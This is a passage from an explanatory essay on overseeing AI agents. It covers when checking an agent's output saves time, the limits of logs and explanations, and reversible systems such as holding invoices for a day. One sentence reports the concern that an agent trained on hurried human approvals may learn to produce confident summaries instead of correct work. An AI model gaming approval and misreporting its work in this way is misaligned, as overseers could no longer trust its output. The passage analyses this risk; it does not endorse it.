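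Software can similarly make errors easier to fix. In the earlier calculation, an error took 200 minutes to fix, so a five-minute check with an 80% catch rate was worthwhile when the chance of an error was above 3.1%. If the company held each batch of invoices for a day and could correct them automatically, fixing an error might take 20 minutes. Checking would then save the programmer time only if the chance of an error were above 31%, so she could skim almost everything and do little harm.

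Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools, such as explanations and detailed logs, help, but they doubt that tools will solve the problem, because people rarely read every detail and a wrong explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. They also argue that AI developers could make agents trustworthy enough to need no oversight only through advances nobody has yet demonstrated. They add that poor oversight could make agents worse. If developers train an agent on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries instead of correct work.

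The case for forgiving systems is strong for routine actions that are easy to undo. These systems don't require a perfect agent or an operator who reads logs, and an undo button works better than asking people to concentrate harder. But somebody has to foresee the error. A company can hold its invoices for a day, but the delay is useless if nobody notices the extra pence from a rounding mistake before they go out. Once a person has spotted the mistake, she can write a test that catches it in every later change, however tired she is. Until then, catching it depends on someone who knows the rounding rule and reads the affected line.
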